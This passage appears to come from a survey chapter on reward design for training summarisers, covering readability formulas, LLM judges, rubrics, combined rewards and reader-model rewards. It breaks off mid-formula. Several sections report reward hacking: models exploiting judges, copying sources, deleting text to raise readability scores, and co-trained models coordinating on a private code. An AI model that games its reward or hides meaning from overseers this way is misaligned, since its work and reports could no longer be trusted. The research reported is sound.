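In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025) compared eight readability formulas with human judgement. They used an existing set of 60 summaries of 10 scientific papers. Experts had written some of the summaries and the language model GPT-3 the others, and annotators had rated them for reading ease on a scale from 1 to 5. Flesch-Kincaid had a correlation of only 0.16 with the average ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The best formula was Dale-Chall, which checks words against a list of familiar ones, at 0.37. Five language models that rated the summaries themselves all did better than any formula, with correlations from 0.45 to 0.56.

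Flesch Reading Ease uses the same two averages as Flesch-Kincaid but reached a higher figure, 0.29. Relative to sentence length, it gives word length nearly three times as much weight as Flesch-Kincaid does, so the difference may mean that hard words troubled these readers more than long sentences did.

Sixty summaries is a small sample, however. If the summaries were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be −0.10 to 0.40 for Flesch-Kincaid, 0.13 to 0.57 for Dale-Chall and 0.36 to 0.71 for the best language model, Llama 3.3 70B. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because there are six summaries of each paper. Cachola and colleagues also report the best of three prompts, which slightly inflates the language models' results. The data are good evidence that Flesch-Kincaid is a weak guide and fair evidence that language models are a better one. They are little help in choosing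 a language model, since on Kendall's tau, which measures agreement on rank order, Llama 3.3 70B comes second to last of the five and the much smaller Mistral 7B comes first.

The correlations also pool summaries of ten different papers, whereas a training reward has to rank several summaries of the same paper. A score could do well at one task and badly at the other.

Flesch-Kincaid's disagreements with the other ratings are easier to interpret in individual summaries. One summary, about a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome, described the condition as "a very serious lung disease". Annotators gave the summary 4.05 out of 5, but Flesch-Kincaid put it at grade 13.9. A children's summary about wind power scored 16.5, probably because of long but familiar words such as "electricity". A medical abstract full of undefined acronyms such as "GCDC" and "SPE" scored only 10.0, although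 Llama rated it 1 out of 5. Across ten collections of summaries, Flesch-Kincaid ranked computer science abstracts written for experts as the second most readable, while Llama ranked them last.

Cardon and Doğruöz (2025), in *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification*, found similarly weak agreement in a larger set of 600 simplified sentences, each rated for simplicity by 15 people. They computed the usual formulas and 1,066 other text features, such as word frequency, variety of vocabulary and use of conjunctions, and none correlated with the ratings at more than about 0.2. The sentences were not summaries, but the result makes it less likely that Cachola and colleagues' low figures are an accident of their sample.

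### Early readability rewards

*Generating Summaries with Controllable Readability Levels* (2023) trained a summariser to write at the reading level the user requests. The reward is a bell curve centred on that level, so it falls if the summary is too simple or too hard. *RAG-RLRC-LaySum at BioLaySumm* (2024) describes a similar reward for lay summaries of biomedical papers, based on Flesch Reading Ease. (The printed formula is inverted, so the reward is zero at the target and grows with the distance from it.) *Health Text Simplification* (2024) combined a Flesch-Kincaid reward with either a score for keeping the meaning or a classifier that estimates whether a text is an original or a simplified version.

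The most informative early example is *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower* (Wang, Sterman and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system that rewrites the abstracts of scientific papers. Its data paired 3,430 abstracts with the "significance statements" that one journal asks scientists to write for non-specialists. Training the system to imitate these statements could improve readability only a little, because they scored less than one grade level below the abstracts and used words that were no more common. Training was unstable when a readability formula was the reward, and the rewritten abstracts often kept their technical terms.

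Wang and colleagues then split the reward into two parts, average sentence length and how often the words occur in English Wikipedia, with more weight on word frequency. The frequency part discourages the acronyms, which are short but rare. A 2-billion-parameter model trained this way lowered the reading level by about six grades, from postgraduate to high school, roughly twice the reduction from imitation. These figures also come from grade formulas, which use sentence length as the reward does, so part of the gain may come simply from splitting sentences. Wang and colleagues also report that the rewritten abstracts stayed accurate.

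### Simple answers to health questions

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *REPQA*, trained models to answer patients' questions, such as why sleep apnea is dangerous. There was no source text to summarise, but the reward would work just as well for a summary:

$$r = -\left(|g - 6| + \rho + 50\,\nu\right).$$

Here $g$ is the Flesch-Kincaid grade and $\rho$ is the percentage of words that appear on a list of 2,058 medical terms. $\nu$ is 1 if a judge model labels the answer useless, for instance because it only restates the question, and 0 otherwise. Each percentage point of medical terms lowers the reward as much as each grade of distance from the target, and a useless answer lowers it more than any plausible amount of jargon.

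The reward doesn't measure whether the answer is right or complete. Qiu and colleagues tested that separately by giving another language model only the answer and asking it a multiple-choice question about the facts. They trained with GRPO and with a variant that puts more of the penalty for medical terms on the tokens of those terms. The table compares models trained with the variant to the same models before training, when a prompt asked them to write simply. Results are averaged over all 533 test questions.

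| Model | Grade | Medical terms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt only | 6.0 | 3.5% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 5.8 | 1.9% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompt only | 4.4 | 3.1% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained | 5.4 | 1.0% | 80% |

Llama and a third model, BioMistral, became less accurate in all four categories of question, while Qwen became more accurate in all four. The models' starting points may explain some of this. With only a prompt, Qwen wrote well below the target grade, and the reward, which penalises text that is too simple, raised its grade level. Llama was already at grade 6, so it could gain little in readability and mostly dropped medical terms. But Qwen dropped even more of them, so the loss of terms can't fully explain the difference in accuracy. Qwen's gain also depends on the baseline, because without any instruction to write simply it wrote at about grade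 9 and reached 85% accuracy.

The errors that Qiu and colleagues describe are mostly omissions. Asked about cholesterol drugs, one trained model named statins and merged the other drug classes into one vague sentence. The penalty for useless answers doesn't prevent this, because an answer that names only statins is still useful. The reward also gives little credit for explaining a term. If a 20-word answer contains one listed term, adding a plain ten-word definition lowers the share of terms from 5% to 3.3%, while deleting the term lowers it to zero.

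### Edits that keep the meaning

Parkar, Marimuthu and colleagues (2026), in *RLDE*, built penalties for lost content into the reward itself. Their system edits essays, most of them by learners of English. At each sentence it chooses to insert, delete or replace a few words or to leave the sentence alone, and it receives a reward for the change in the paragraph:

$$R = 0.40\,\Delta_{\text{read}} + 0.35\,\Delta_{\text{ppl}} + 0.25\,\Delta_{\text{gram}} - 2.0\max(0,\,0.85 - s) - 1.5\max(0,\,0.80 - \ell).$$

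The first three terms are improvements in Flesch Reading Ease, perplexity (how poorly a language model predicts the text) and grammar. The term $s$ is the similarity between embeddings of the paragraph before and after the edit, and $\ell$ is the new length divided by the old. Both penalties are zero until an edit crosses the threshold. Each edit is compared only with the previous version, so small losses could add up over several edits without penalty, although the system can change at most five existing tokens at a time.

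With the full reward, Reading Ease rose by an average of 10.1 points, similarity to the original stayed at 0.93, and the edited text was 97% of the original length. Without the meaning penalty, Reading Ease rose by 14.2 points, but similarity fell to 0.62 and length to 55%, even though the length penalty remained. The system had learned to delete text, and its success rate at correcting errors fell from 56.2% to 18.5%.

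Parkar and colleagues did not test factual accuracy directly, and the 0.93 comes from the same kind of embedding as the penalty. But three annotators compared 200 edited paragraphs with the originals and gave them 4.9 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, against 4.5 for edits by GPT-4. This is reasonable evidence that the penalties worked. The evidence that the essays became easier to read is much weaker. The annotators rated grammar, fluency and coherence, but not reading ease. The gain of 10.1 points is about what the full stop achieved in the 20-word example. When Parkar and colleagues removed the readability term, the gain fell to 2.4 points, and the system still corrected errors almost as often.

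Neither of these systems writes summaries. Recent work on plain-language summaries usually uses readability formulas for evaluation instead of training. *Improving Health Literacy through Lay Summarization of Radiological Reports* (2026), for example, reports Flesch-Kincaid and Dale-Chall scores for finished summaries. The evidence on readability rewards for summarisers therefore comes mainly from the 2023 and 2024 systems and from later results on answers and essays.

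### Readable for whom

Cachola and colleagues trace part of the readability formulas' failure to their origin in education. A school needs to know whether a text suits pupils with a certain number of years of schooling. A plain-language summary is for an adult who may read well but lacks the background, and who needs explanations more than short words. A neurologist finds "ptosis" easier than any explanation of it, but the word is a barrier for a patient, so no grade level suits both.

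Other readers have needs that neither description covers. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Dyslexia-Friendly Text Summarization Using GPT-4o* (2026) aims for a Reading Ease of 90 or more, but notes that nobody has validated this threshold for people with dyslexia. The formula makes even less sense for summaries of one person's activity that are meant for another model. *RLPF* (2024) trained a summariser to write such summaries, rewarding it for how well a model could make predictions from them. Reading Ease rose slightly on two datasets and fell from 47 to 23 on the third. The paper argues that summaries of nuanced behaviour may need the longer words and sentences that the formula penalises.

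With a readability formula, the developer can describe the reader only by changing the target grade, whereas a language-model judge's prompt can describe the reader in words. The best prompt in Cachola and colleagues' test told the model to assume an adult reader from the general population and not to use readability formulas. Another prompt could describe a newly qualified nurse or a patient with a heart condition, but the test gives no evidence on how well a judge would match those readers.

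### A formula, a judge or a test

The readability formula's main advantages as a reward are that it takes almost no compute and always gives the same text the same score. Its weaknesses are also predictable, so a developer can check summaries for chopped sentences, acronyms, missing definitions and lost detail. A two-sided target limits how far the summariser can take any of these, but it doesn't change what the formula counts.

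A language-model judge can reward a summary for explaining a term, and it doesn't simply favour short texts. Llama gave an average of 1.86 out of 5 to one-sentence summaries written for experts and 4.40 to much longer ones written for children. However, its scores are coarse. If a judge gives all eight summaries in a group a 4, GRPO gets no training signal, so a developer would need a finer scale or an average of several ratings. A judge may also score a text as clear because its training data already covered the terms.

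Qiu and colleagues asked four models to sort texts into school-level bands and found that the models did poorly on the harder texts. The right answers came from the Flesch-Kincaid formula, though, so the result may reflect flaws in the formula as much as in the models. A greater worry is that a summariser trained on a judge's scores might learn to add needless definitions or a friendly tone. Cachola and colleagues' results don't rule this out, because the summaries they rated had not been optimised for the judge. The experiment described earlier, in which a model exploited its judge at every strength of the KL penalty, gives reason to expect similar exploitation here.

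A comprehension test measures what readers understand from a text, so it is a downstream-task reward. In *KnowledgeGain*, Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) ask readers the same questions before and after they read a science article and measure the increase in the share of correct answers. The first test would make no difference in GRPO, because all the summaries in a group have the same source and questions, so the score before reading is a constant that cancels when the group's average is subtracted. The first test does matter when a developer compares articles on different subjects, because an article can get a high score on the second test by covering what readers already know.

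Asking people is too slow for training, so Soós and colleagues simulate readers with a language model and use the results to rank articles and select training data. An ordinary language model simulates readers poorly because it answers too many questions correctly and never answers "I do not know", so difficult prose barely lowers a text's score. Telling the model to act like a student hardly helped. Soós and colleagues then had the model write down what a reader would remember, answer from those notes alone, and give a probability for each option, including "I do not know". Modelling this uncertainty brought the largest improvement.

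The simulated readers then matched the human ones fairly well on news articles and abstracts. The humans were 30 undergraduates in science and engineering, so simulating patients or children would require a new calibration. The match was worse for social media posts, where the simulated share of "I do not know" answers was off by an average of 22 percentage points, compared with about one point for news and abstracts. Soós and colleagues attribute this to the posts being short and leaving much unsaid, which is also true of many summaries.

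## Combining several criteria in one reward

Rewarding one quality often lowers another. For example, some consistency and readability rewards made summaries less detailed. To counter this, developers can reward several qualities at once, as some of the systems described above do, including the essay editor. Each training step makes only one update, so the developer has to merge the scores, and the way they are merged determines how much of one quality the summariser can lose in exchange for another.

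### Sums and minimums

The usual method is a weighted sum. If $r_k$ is the score on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ its weight, the reward is

$$R = \sum_k w_k r_k.$$

The weights determine how large a gain in one criterion offsets a given loss in another. If consistency has twice the weight of fluency, a gain of 0.1 in consistency offsets a loss of 0.2 in fluency.

A sum also lets high scores offset a very low one. Suppose one summary scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 on four criteria, and another scores 0.7 on all four. The first has the higher average, 0.75 against 0.70, even if the 0.3 is for factual consistency. A reward equal to the lowest score reverses the order, giving the first summary 0.3 and the second 0.7. Multiplying the scores is a compromise, and the geometric mean (the fourth root of the product) gives the first summary 0.68, just below the second's 0.70.

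Using the minimum score as the reward encourages improvement only in the weakest criterion. While that criterion stands at 0.7, another can fall from 0.9 to 0.75 without penalty. The scores must also be on a common scale, since a school grade and a probability have no sensible minimum. If one scorer is harsher than the others, its criterion may be the only one that ever affects training.

For the hospital memo, either method resolves the earlier conflict, in which the entailment reward reinforced the vague summary A and the question reward reinforced the false summary C. Averaging the two rewards gives A 0.5, C 0.375 and the two good summaries 1 each, so the advantages are −0.77 for A, −1.21 for C and +0.99 for each good summary. Taking the minimum gives both A and C zero. Early in training, a group may contain only summaries like A and C, and the minimum would then provide no training signal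 because the rewards would be equal. The average would still favour the vague summary over the false one.

### When the updates conflict

A developer can also keep the rewards separate and alternate between them during training. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (Pasunuru and Bansal, 2018) used one reward for including important information and another for entailment, switching between them with each small batch of training examples. This avoids adding scores on different scales, but one batch can undo the previous batch's improvements.

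Gradient projection deals with such conflicts directly. Each criterion produces its own update, a list of changes to the model's parameters. Two updates $g_1$ and $g_2$ conflict when their dot product is negative, which means that a small step along one lowers the other criterion's expected reward. In that case the method removes the harmful part of the first update:

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2 \rVert^2}\, g_2.$$

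In a model with two parameters, the updates for two criteria might be (1, 0) and (−1, 1). Their dot product is −1 and the squared length of the second is 2, so the formula adds half of the second update to the first, giving (0.5, 0.5). This is at right angles to (−1, 1), so a small step along it leaves the second criterion unchanged. Adjusting the second update in the same way gives (0, 1).

The original updates add up to (0, 1), which does not improve the first criterion. The adjusted updates add up to (0.5, 1.5), which improves the first criterion and helps the second as much as before. The adjustment requires a separate gradient calculation for every criterion, and its guarantee holds only for small steps and only on the summaries in the current batch.

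### An early test on four criteria

*Multi-Dimensional Optimization for Text Summarization via Reinforcement Learning* (Ryu, Do and colleagues, 2024) tested both the minimum and gradient projection. It used PPO on BART and T5, older models already trained to summarise by imitation. UniEval, an evaluation model that answers questions about a summary, scored coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance (whether the summary includes only important content).

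For comparison, Ryu and colleagues also tried adding the four rewards together, and adding the four training losses, which amounts to adding the four updates without projection. These are the results for the larger BART model on BillSum, a dataset of US legislation:

| Method | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.884 | 0.865 | 0.864 | 0.843 | 0.864 |
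| Sum of rewards | 0.922 | 0.931 | 0.465 | 0.916 | 0.809 |
| Sum of losses | 0.892 | 0.887 | 0.872 | 0.861 | 0.878 |
| Lowest score | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.882 | 0.869 | 0.886 |
| Gradient projection | 0.900 | 0.895 | 0.877 | 0.871 | 0.886 |

Summing the rewards produced the highest scores on three criteria but ruined fluency. Ryu and colleagues take this as evidence that simply summing rewards makes a summariser's performance more uneven across criteria. But the average score on the test documents also fell, even though the training was meant to raise it, and a trade-off between criteria can't explain that. One possible cause is the KL penalty. Adding four scores makes the reward about four times as large, so unless the developer raises $\beta$ to match, the penalty is only a quarter as strong relative to the reward. Adding the losses, each with its own KL penalty, also weights the criteria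 equally, and this method's average was only 0.008 below those of the two more elaborate methods. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for scaling rewards carefully than for avoiding sums.

UniEval computed both the reward and these results, so the human ratings matter more. Three experts on government documents compared summaries of ten bills. Their average rating for consistency with the source rose from 3.81 to 4.17 with the minimum and to 4.42 with projection. Their average rating for conciseness rose from 3.76 to about 4.75 with either method.

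The summaries had also shrunk, from an average of 73 words to 39 with the minimum and 37 with projection. The experts judged whether a summary contained only the most important information, but were not asked whether anything important was missing. Some may have been missing from the summaries of news articles, where QuestEval, a metric that partly measures whether the summary answers questions written from the source, fell from 0.594 to about 0.555. On the bills it rose slightly. Combining four criteria protects only those four, and none of them directly rewarded completeness.

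### Topics, preferences and word overlap

*Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of reward for summarising several documents at once, using the same half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for each.

Their own reward compares the topics of a news article with those of its summary. A 7-billion-parameter model extracts ten topic phrases from the article and five from the summary, and another model turns the phrases into embeddings. Coverage is the average similarity between each article topic and its closest match in the summary, and precision is the average similarity between each summary topic and its closest match in the article. The topic reward is the harmonic mean of the two, which is closer to the lower value than an ordinary average is. With a coverage of 0.9 and a precision of 0.3, the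 harmonic mean is 0.45 and the ordinary average is 0.6.

The full reward adds a score for being close to a target length. Here the spread of the scores matters as much as the weights, because under GRPO only differences between summaries count. If consistency scores in a group range from 0.90 to 0.94 and length scores from 0.2 to 0.9, length decides nearly the whole ranking, even with equal weights. Li, Xu and colleagues therefore divide each weight by the standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of its scores and multiply it by a factor $f_k$ that expresses its importance:

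$$w_k = \frac{f_k / \sigma_k}{\sum_j f_j / \sigma_j}.$$

They set the factor to 2 for topics and 1 for length. If topic scores had a standard deviation of 0.05 and length scores 0.2, the weights would be 0.89 and 0.11, and a typical difference in topic score would count twice as much as a typical difference in length score. The correction is approximate because the standard deviations come from a sample of many sources, and the spread among summaries of one source may differ.

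The other two rewards were the score of a ready-made model of human preferences and word overlap with a reference summary. All the reward-trained models also received the length reward. These are the results on Multi-News, a collection of news stories that each come with several source articles:

| Training | Word overlap with reference | Embedding similarity to reference | Topic coverage | Topic precision |
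|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 0.721 | 0.513 | 0.622 |
| Human-preference reward | 15.6 | 0.706 | 0.492 | 0.583 |
| Topic reward | 20.2 | 0.798 | 0.540 | 0.676 |
| Word-overlap reward | 21.6 | 0.802 | 0.533 | 0.670 |
| Topic and word-overlap rewards | 23.4 | 0.823 | 0.543 | 0.683 |
| Imitation of references | 23.2 | 0.813 | 0.529 | 0.665 |

The topic reward improved word overlap and similarity without using any references. Better length control can't explain this, because the model trained on the human-preference reward received the same length reward and improved far less. The size of the topic extractor doesn't explain much either, since an extractor with half a billion parameters did almost as well. But the preference reward came from a single model with 0.3 billion parameters, so we can't conclude much about human preferences in general from its weak results.

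Models trained on word overlap and the topic reward together scored higher on each measure than models trained on that measure alone. The same happened on a second dataset, where the models wrote related-work paragraphs for scientific papers. So combining two rewards doesn't have to mean doing worse on either, at least when they measure different aspects of the same goal.

However, most of these measures resemble one of the rewards, and no people rated the finished summaries. GPT-4.1 compared 100 pairs of news summaries, reading each pair in both orders, and chose the topic-trained model over the untrained one in 74% of the comparisons. It chose the model trained on both rewards over the imitation model in about 75%. It did not compare either with the preference-trained model. Two members of the team also checked 200 summaries for excessive repetition of topic words and found none.

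Li, Xu and colleagues also considered the entailment metric SummaC. In a preliminary test, it sometimes scored an untrained model's summary higher than the human reference because the model had mostly copied the first paragraph of a source. Adding a second criterion would help only if it penalised copying. Without such a penalty, models trained on several criteria can still learn to copy, as Nagori (2026) found in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*. He trained question-answering models on combinations of easily computed word-based scores that stood in for the criteria of automatic judges. Copying appeared under every weighting he tested that gave credit for overlap with the source.

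A capped penalty for bad formatting made copying worse. The copy rate was 0.99 with the penalty and 0.27 with a cleaning step alone. This may be because once every answer in a group reaches the cap, the penalty cancels out and only the other scores distinguish the answers. When Nagori counted only answers the models had stated themselves, the trained models averaged 21% accuracy on medical research questions, compared with 51% for the original model.

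### Rubrics and the judges that apply them

Developers now often state their criteria as a rubric, a list of plain-language requirements that a language-model judge uses to check each output. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) applies this to reasoning in expert fields such as medicine, with a separate checklist for each prompt. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, its best method scored up to 28% higher in relative terms than training on a simple rating scale. HealthBench also grades answers by rubric, which may have favoured this kind of training.

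In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues stress the value of partial credit. Their judge scores each criterion separately and can have access to material that the model being trained isn't shown. Partial credit is useful with GRPO because a pass-or-fail reward often gives every output in a group the same score.

A rubric for the hospital memo might award 3 points for naming Ward B, 2 for the size of the overdose, 1 each for the number of pumps, the date and full sentences, and 5 for not contradicting the memo. The correct sentence B then scores 13, the correct list D 12, the vague summary A 6 and the false summary C 5. The rubric separates B from D, which neither of the original rewards could do. But it is still a weighted sum. If the last item were worth 3 points instead of 5, the vague summary would drop to 4 and rank below the false one.

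When a language model writes the rubric, the criteria themselves can also be poor. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that Meta first reported in September 2026. The team took good computer science papers, removed one section from each, such as the abstract or the conclusion, and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges. When asked only which version was better, the judges chose the model's section over the expert's original in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the pairing. When a judge applied a standard rubric that GPT-5.6 had generated for the paper, the model's section scored higher every time.

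Li, Jin and colleagues trace this to the content of the rubrics, which were long checklists of the paper's claims, methods and results. They therefore rewarded a section that briefly restated the whole paper and penalised an expert who had left details out on purpose. An exhaustive checklist is an especially poor guide for a summary, because summarising is mostly choosing what to include. The length limit was also necessary, because without it models tended to write sections two or three times as long as the originals and scored more highly for it.

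The argument assumes that the experts' sections were better. The team did not test this by having people compare the originals with the replacements, and the freelance writers in the news benchmark described earlier did no better than the best language model. Rubrics that the team later adjusted to favour expert writing provide some indirect support. They scored well-written human papers 1.39 points above GPT-5.6 and poorly written ones only 0.37 points above it, and there is no obvious reason for that difference if the rubrics only detected human authorship.

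The team repeatedly revised the instructions for generating rubrics so that experts' sections would score higher relative to a model's. On five held-out papers, the experts went from 4.2 points behind the model to 2.8 points ahead. The new rubrics gave credit for being concise and for keeping to the section's purpose.

The team then used GRPO to train a 27-billion-parameter model on these rubrics, and after each round of training generated new ones that targeted its remaining faults. The table gives the scores on all three sets of rubrics, on a scale where the experts' sections score 10:

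| Stage | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| After training on the first | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| After training on the first two | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 9.6 |

Training on the first rubrics raised the score on those rubrics by 2.9 points and lowered the score on the second by 3.4. The team ranks models by the lowest of the three scores, so that a high score on one set of rubrics cannot hide a loss on another. The most informative result is the rise from 8.4 to 9.6 on the third rubrics, which were not used in training. Team members also preferred the trained model to the original by 16 to 2 in a small blind test on sections of their own papers.

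Good rubrics still need a capable judge. With rubrics adjusted in the same way for fiction and for Wikipedia articles, three stronger judges ranked human writing above a model's, but a 27-billion-parameter judge ranked it below. Simple counts can help control features that even a stronger judge misses. When the team used a stronger judge to train a model to continue stories, the model's average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human text. The team then multiplied the rubric reward by a score, computed by a short program, for how closely features such as sentence length matched the human text. Average sentence length fell to 20 words, and the rubric score did not change.

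### The hidden weights in an overall preference

When people say which of two summaries they prefer, they also combine several criteria, but nobody has chosen the weights. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, estimated them. They collected 900 texts from several language models and from human references, including summaries of news articles. One group of crowdworkers gave each text an overall rating from 1 to 5. A separate group marked which of ten kinds of error it contained. The researchers then fitted a regression of the form

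$$\text{rating} \approx b - \sum_k w_k e_k,$$

where $b$ is the expected rating of a text with no errors, $e_k$ shows whether a text has error $k$, and $w_k$ is the number of points that the error costs.

Refusing a reasonable request carried the largest penalty. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the input (for a summary, the source) carried much smaller penalties. Four kinds of error, including harmful content and bad grammar, carried no measurable penalty, but they occurred in fewer than 1% of the texts, so this doesn't mean that people ignore them.

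Factual errors may have a low weight because raters don't care much about them or because they don't notice them. A further experiment supports the second explanation. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously, then checked a sample of the outputs themselves. The crowdworkers had missed many factual errors and misrepresentations, more so in assertive texts. If this is the main cause, telling raters that accuracy matters will help less than giving them the time and means to check the source.

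Assertiveness correlated with the overall rating at 0.68, and complexity of language at 0.53. Good texts may sound more confident, so the correlations don't prove that tone raises the rating. But a reward model trained on such ratings could learn to favour a confident tone and harder words, and favouring harder words would work against a readability reward. The correlations also fit the result of Ye and colleagues, described earlier, that training on overall preferences made summaries less consistent with their sources. If training on such a reward model runs for long, the summariser can also exploit the model's own mistakes as well as the raters'.

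Asking raters about each criterion separately makes the weights visible, but it doesn't fully separate the criteria. Hosking and colleagues included some texts that a model had written for a different prompt. Annotators rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the prompt. A bad first impression had apparently influenced their answers to the other questions. A reward that adds up such ratings may count the same impression several times.

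## Rewarding what a reader model gets right from the summary

A downstream-task reward depends on how well a reader model does a task from the summary, so the developer doesn't have to choose and weight quality criteria. A missing date, for example, lowers the reward only if the task depends on it. The developer still chooses the task, the questions and the reader model, and these choices affect the summaries much as weights do.

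### From summary to reward

In a typical training step, a program gives the reader model each new summary and a question, but not the source, and compares the reader's answer with the correct one. The summary's reward is the share of several such questions that the reader answers correctly.

The reader model should answer the same questions for every summary in a GRPO group. If each summary had its own random set of 20 questions and accuracy was 80%, the choice of questions would typically shift a score by about 9 percentage points, and the summariser would learn partly from that noise.

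The reader stays frozen throughout. Laban, Hsi and colleagues (2021), in *The Summary Loop*, explain that two models that learn together could coordinate and cheat. They might settle on a private code in which "blue" stands for Ward B, which would earn a perfect score and tell nobody else anything. (An agent that works from its own summaries runs a similar risk if training changes how it both writes and reads them.)

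Question-answering rewards for summarisers go back to at least 2018, when Arumae and Liu, as cited by Laban and colleagues, turned human-written summaries into fill-in-the-blank questions to train a model that selects sentences. The 2019 version by Scialom and colleagues makes its questions from the source alone. A program hides a name in a source sentence, as in "A pump on ____ gave 5 times the set dose", and the reader model has to recover it from the summary. One score measures the word overlap between the reader's answer and the hidden name, and the other is the probability the reader gives to the correct name.

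The probability matched human ratings of news summaries more closely than the reader's word overlap did. Its rank correlation was 0.31 with relevance and 0.33 with readability, compared with 0.20 and 0.08 for the reader's word overlap. A common measure of overlap with a reference summary had correlations of 0.18 and 0.13.

Scialom and colleagues then trained summarisers on a weighted sum of both question scores and overlap with the reference. Three people rated summaries of 50 articles from 1 to 10:

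| Training | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| Reward for overlap with the reference | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Question scores and overlap, equal weights | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| Question scores and overlap, weights fitted to human ratings | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| The same, plus articles without references | 6.40 | 6.75 |
| Human-written references | 7.27 | 7.40 |

Adding the question scores to the reward raised relevance, and fitting the weights to human ratings kept readability close to its starting level. Training on the extra articles raised relevance further, which was possible only because the question scores don't need reference summaries. But the model was also still trained to imitate references, so the experiment doesn't show what a question reward does by itself.

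### Summaries written for one question

Designers must also choose whether to give the summariser the question. The summariser gets it in *Less Is More* (Cui, Weng and colleagues, 2026), which studies systems where a language model reads search results before answering. Reading long documents takes a lot of compute, so Cui and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter summariser to condense five search results into two sentences for a frozen 14-billion-parameter reader.

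Their reward has two parts:

$$r = \text{exact match} + \alpha \cdot \frac{2 \times \text{shared tokens}}{\text{tokens in the answer} + \text{tokens in the correct answer}}.$$

Exact match is 1 if the reader's answer is identical to the correct one and 0 otherwise. If the correct answer is "1973" and the reader answers "in 1973", the exact match is 0 and, counting words as tokens, the overlap is 2/3. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the reward is 0.33, compared with 1.5 for the exact answer. As with rubrics, partial credit gives GRPO more differences in reward to learn from.

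The summariser first learned to imitate summaries by DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and then trained with GRPO for about five hours on eight GPUs. The table shows the percentage of exact matches on four sets of questions:

| Questions | No documents | Five documents | Untrained summariser | Trained summariser | Tokens: documents / trained summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 21.4 | 38.0 | 31.9 | 41.0 | 712 / 46 |
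| TriviaQA | 53.2 | 64.1 | 58.0 | 65.6 | 715 / 32 |
| HotpotQA | 21.1 | 33.0 | 27.4 | 33.7 | 737 / 36 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 26.1 | 29.6 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 766 / 49 |

The summaries were about a twentieth as long as the documents, yet the reader did better with them on all four sets. With ten documents, the summaries were about 3% of the original length, and the reader scored an average of 3.3 points higher with them than with the full documents. Training by imitation alone did not achieve this. On Natural Questions, the reader scored 34.2% with summaries from the imitation-trained model and 37.7% with DeepSeek-V3's own summaries.

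Cui and colleagues point out that language models use long inputs poorly, so a summary may work better than its source documents because it removes distractions. They tested the summariser on three relevant passages mixed with seven random ones. The summaries beat the full text by 3.0 points, close to their 3.2-point lead with ten ordinary search results. If distraction were the main problem, the random passages should have widened the gap, although nearly relevant passages may distract a reader model more than random ones do.

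Another possibility is that the summariser answers the question itself, sometimes with facts or habits it learned from the training questions. It is rewarded for a correct answer whether or not the documents support it. The results on 2WikiMultihopQA make this possibility plausible, since the documents raised the reader's accuracy by only 3.5 points over having no documents, while the summaries raised it by 10.6.

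However, some of the skill transfers between datasets. A summariser trained on Natural Questions reached 32.2% on HotpotQA, close to the 33.7% reached by one trained on HotpotQA itself.

### Summaries written before the questions

A summary written for one question is of little use once that question is answered. If the summariser doesn't see the question, its summary can serve many tasks, but it has to include whatever a later question might require.

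*Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* applies this to descriptions of what a student knows. The training data came from simulated students, who had mastered some kinds of arithmetic and made systematic mistakes, such as wrongly answering any question that involved a 6. A 12-billion-parameter summariser read 50 of a student's answers and described the student's abilities. A frozen 27-billion-parameter reader then used the description to predict which of 20 other questions the student would answer correctly. The accuracy of these predictions was the summariser's reward.

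Training on 800 students improved the predictions for 200 new ones. Accuracy rose from 92% to 99% for students with no misconceptions and from 74% to 82% for those with three or more. The researchers also had GPT-5 compare the descriptions with the simulated students' true abilities. The descriptions became more specific and more accurate about which operations a student had mastered. But neither the share of real misconceptions they included nor the number of false ones changed significantly.

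A likely reason is that an invented misconception lowers the reward very little. If a description wrongly includes trouble with sevens, the reader makes mistakes only on questions that contain a seven, and a set of 20 may have few of those. One description from a trained model listed difficulty multiplying by 6 or 7, when only 6 caused problems, and left out that the student forgot to carry in addition.

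Real users can supply the task as well. *Generating Query-Relevant Document Summaries via Reinforcement Learning* (Yadav, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studies Walmart's product search, where a ranking model scores how well a product matches a shopper's query. To save time, the ranking model reads only the product's title, which may leave out what the shopper wants. For example, the title of one pet supplement doesn't mention taurine, though its description does. Yadav and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter summariser to condense descriptions into a few phrases, with the frozen ranking model as the reader.

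The reward is

$$r = -\,\lvert f(q, t, s) - l \rvert,$$

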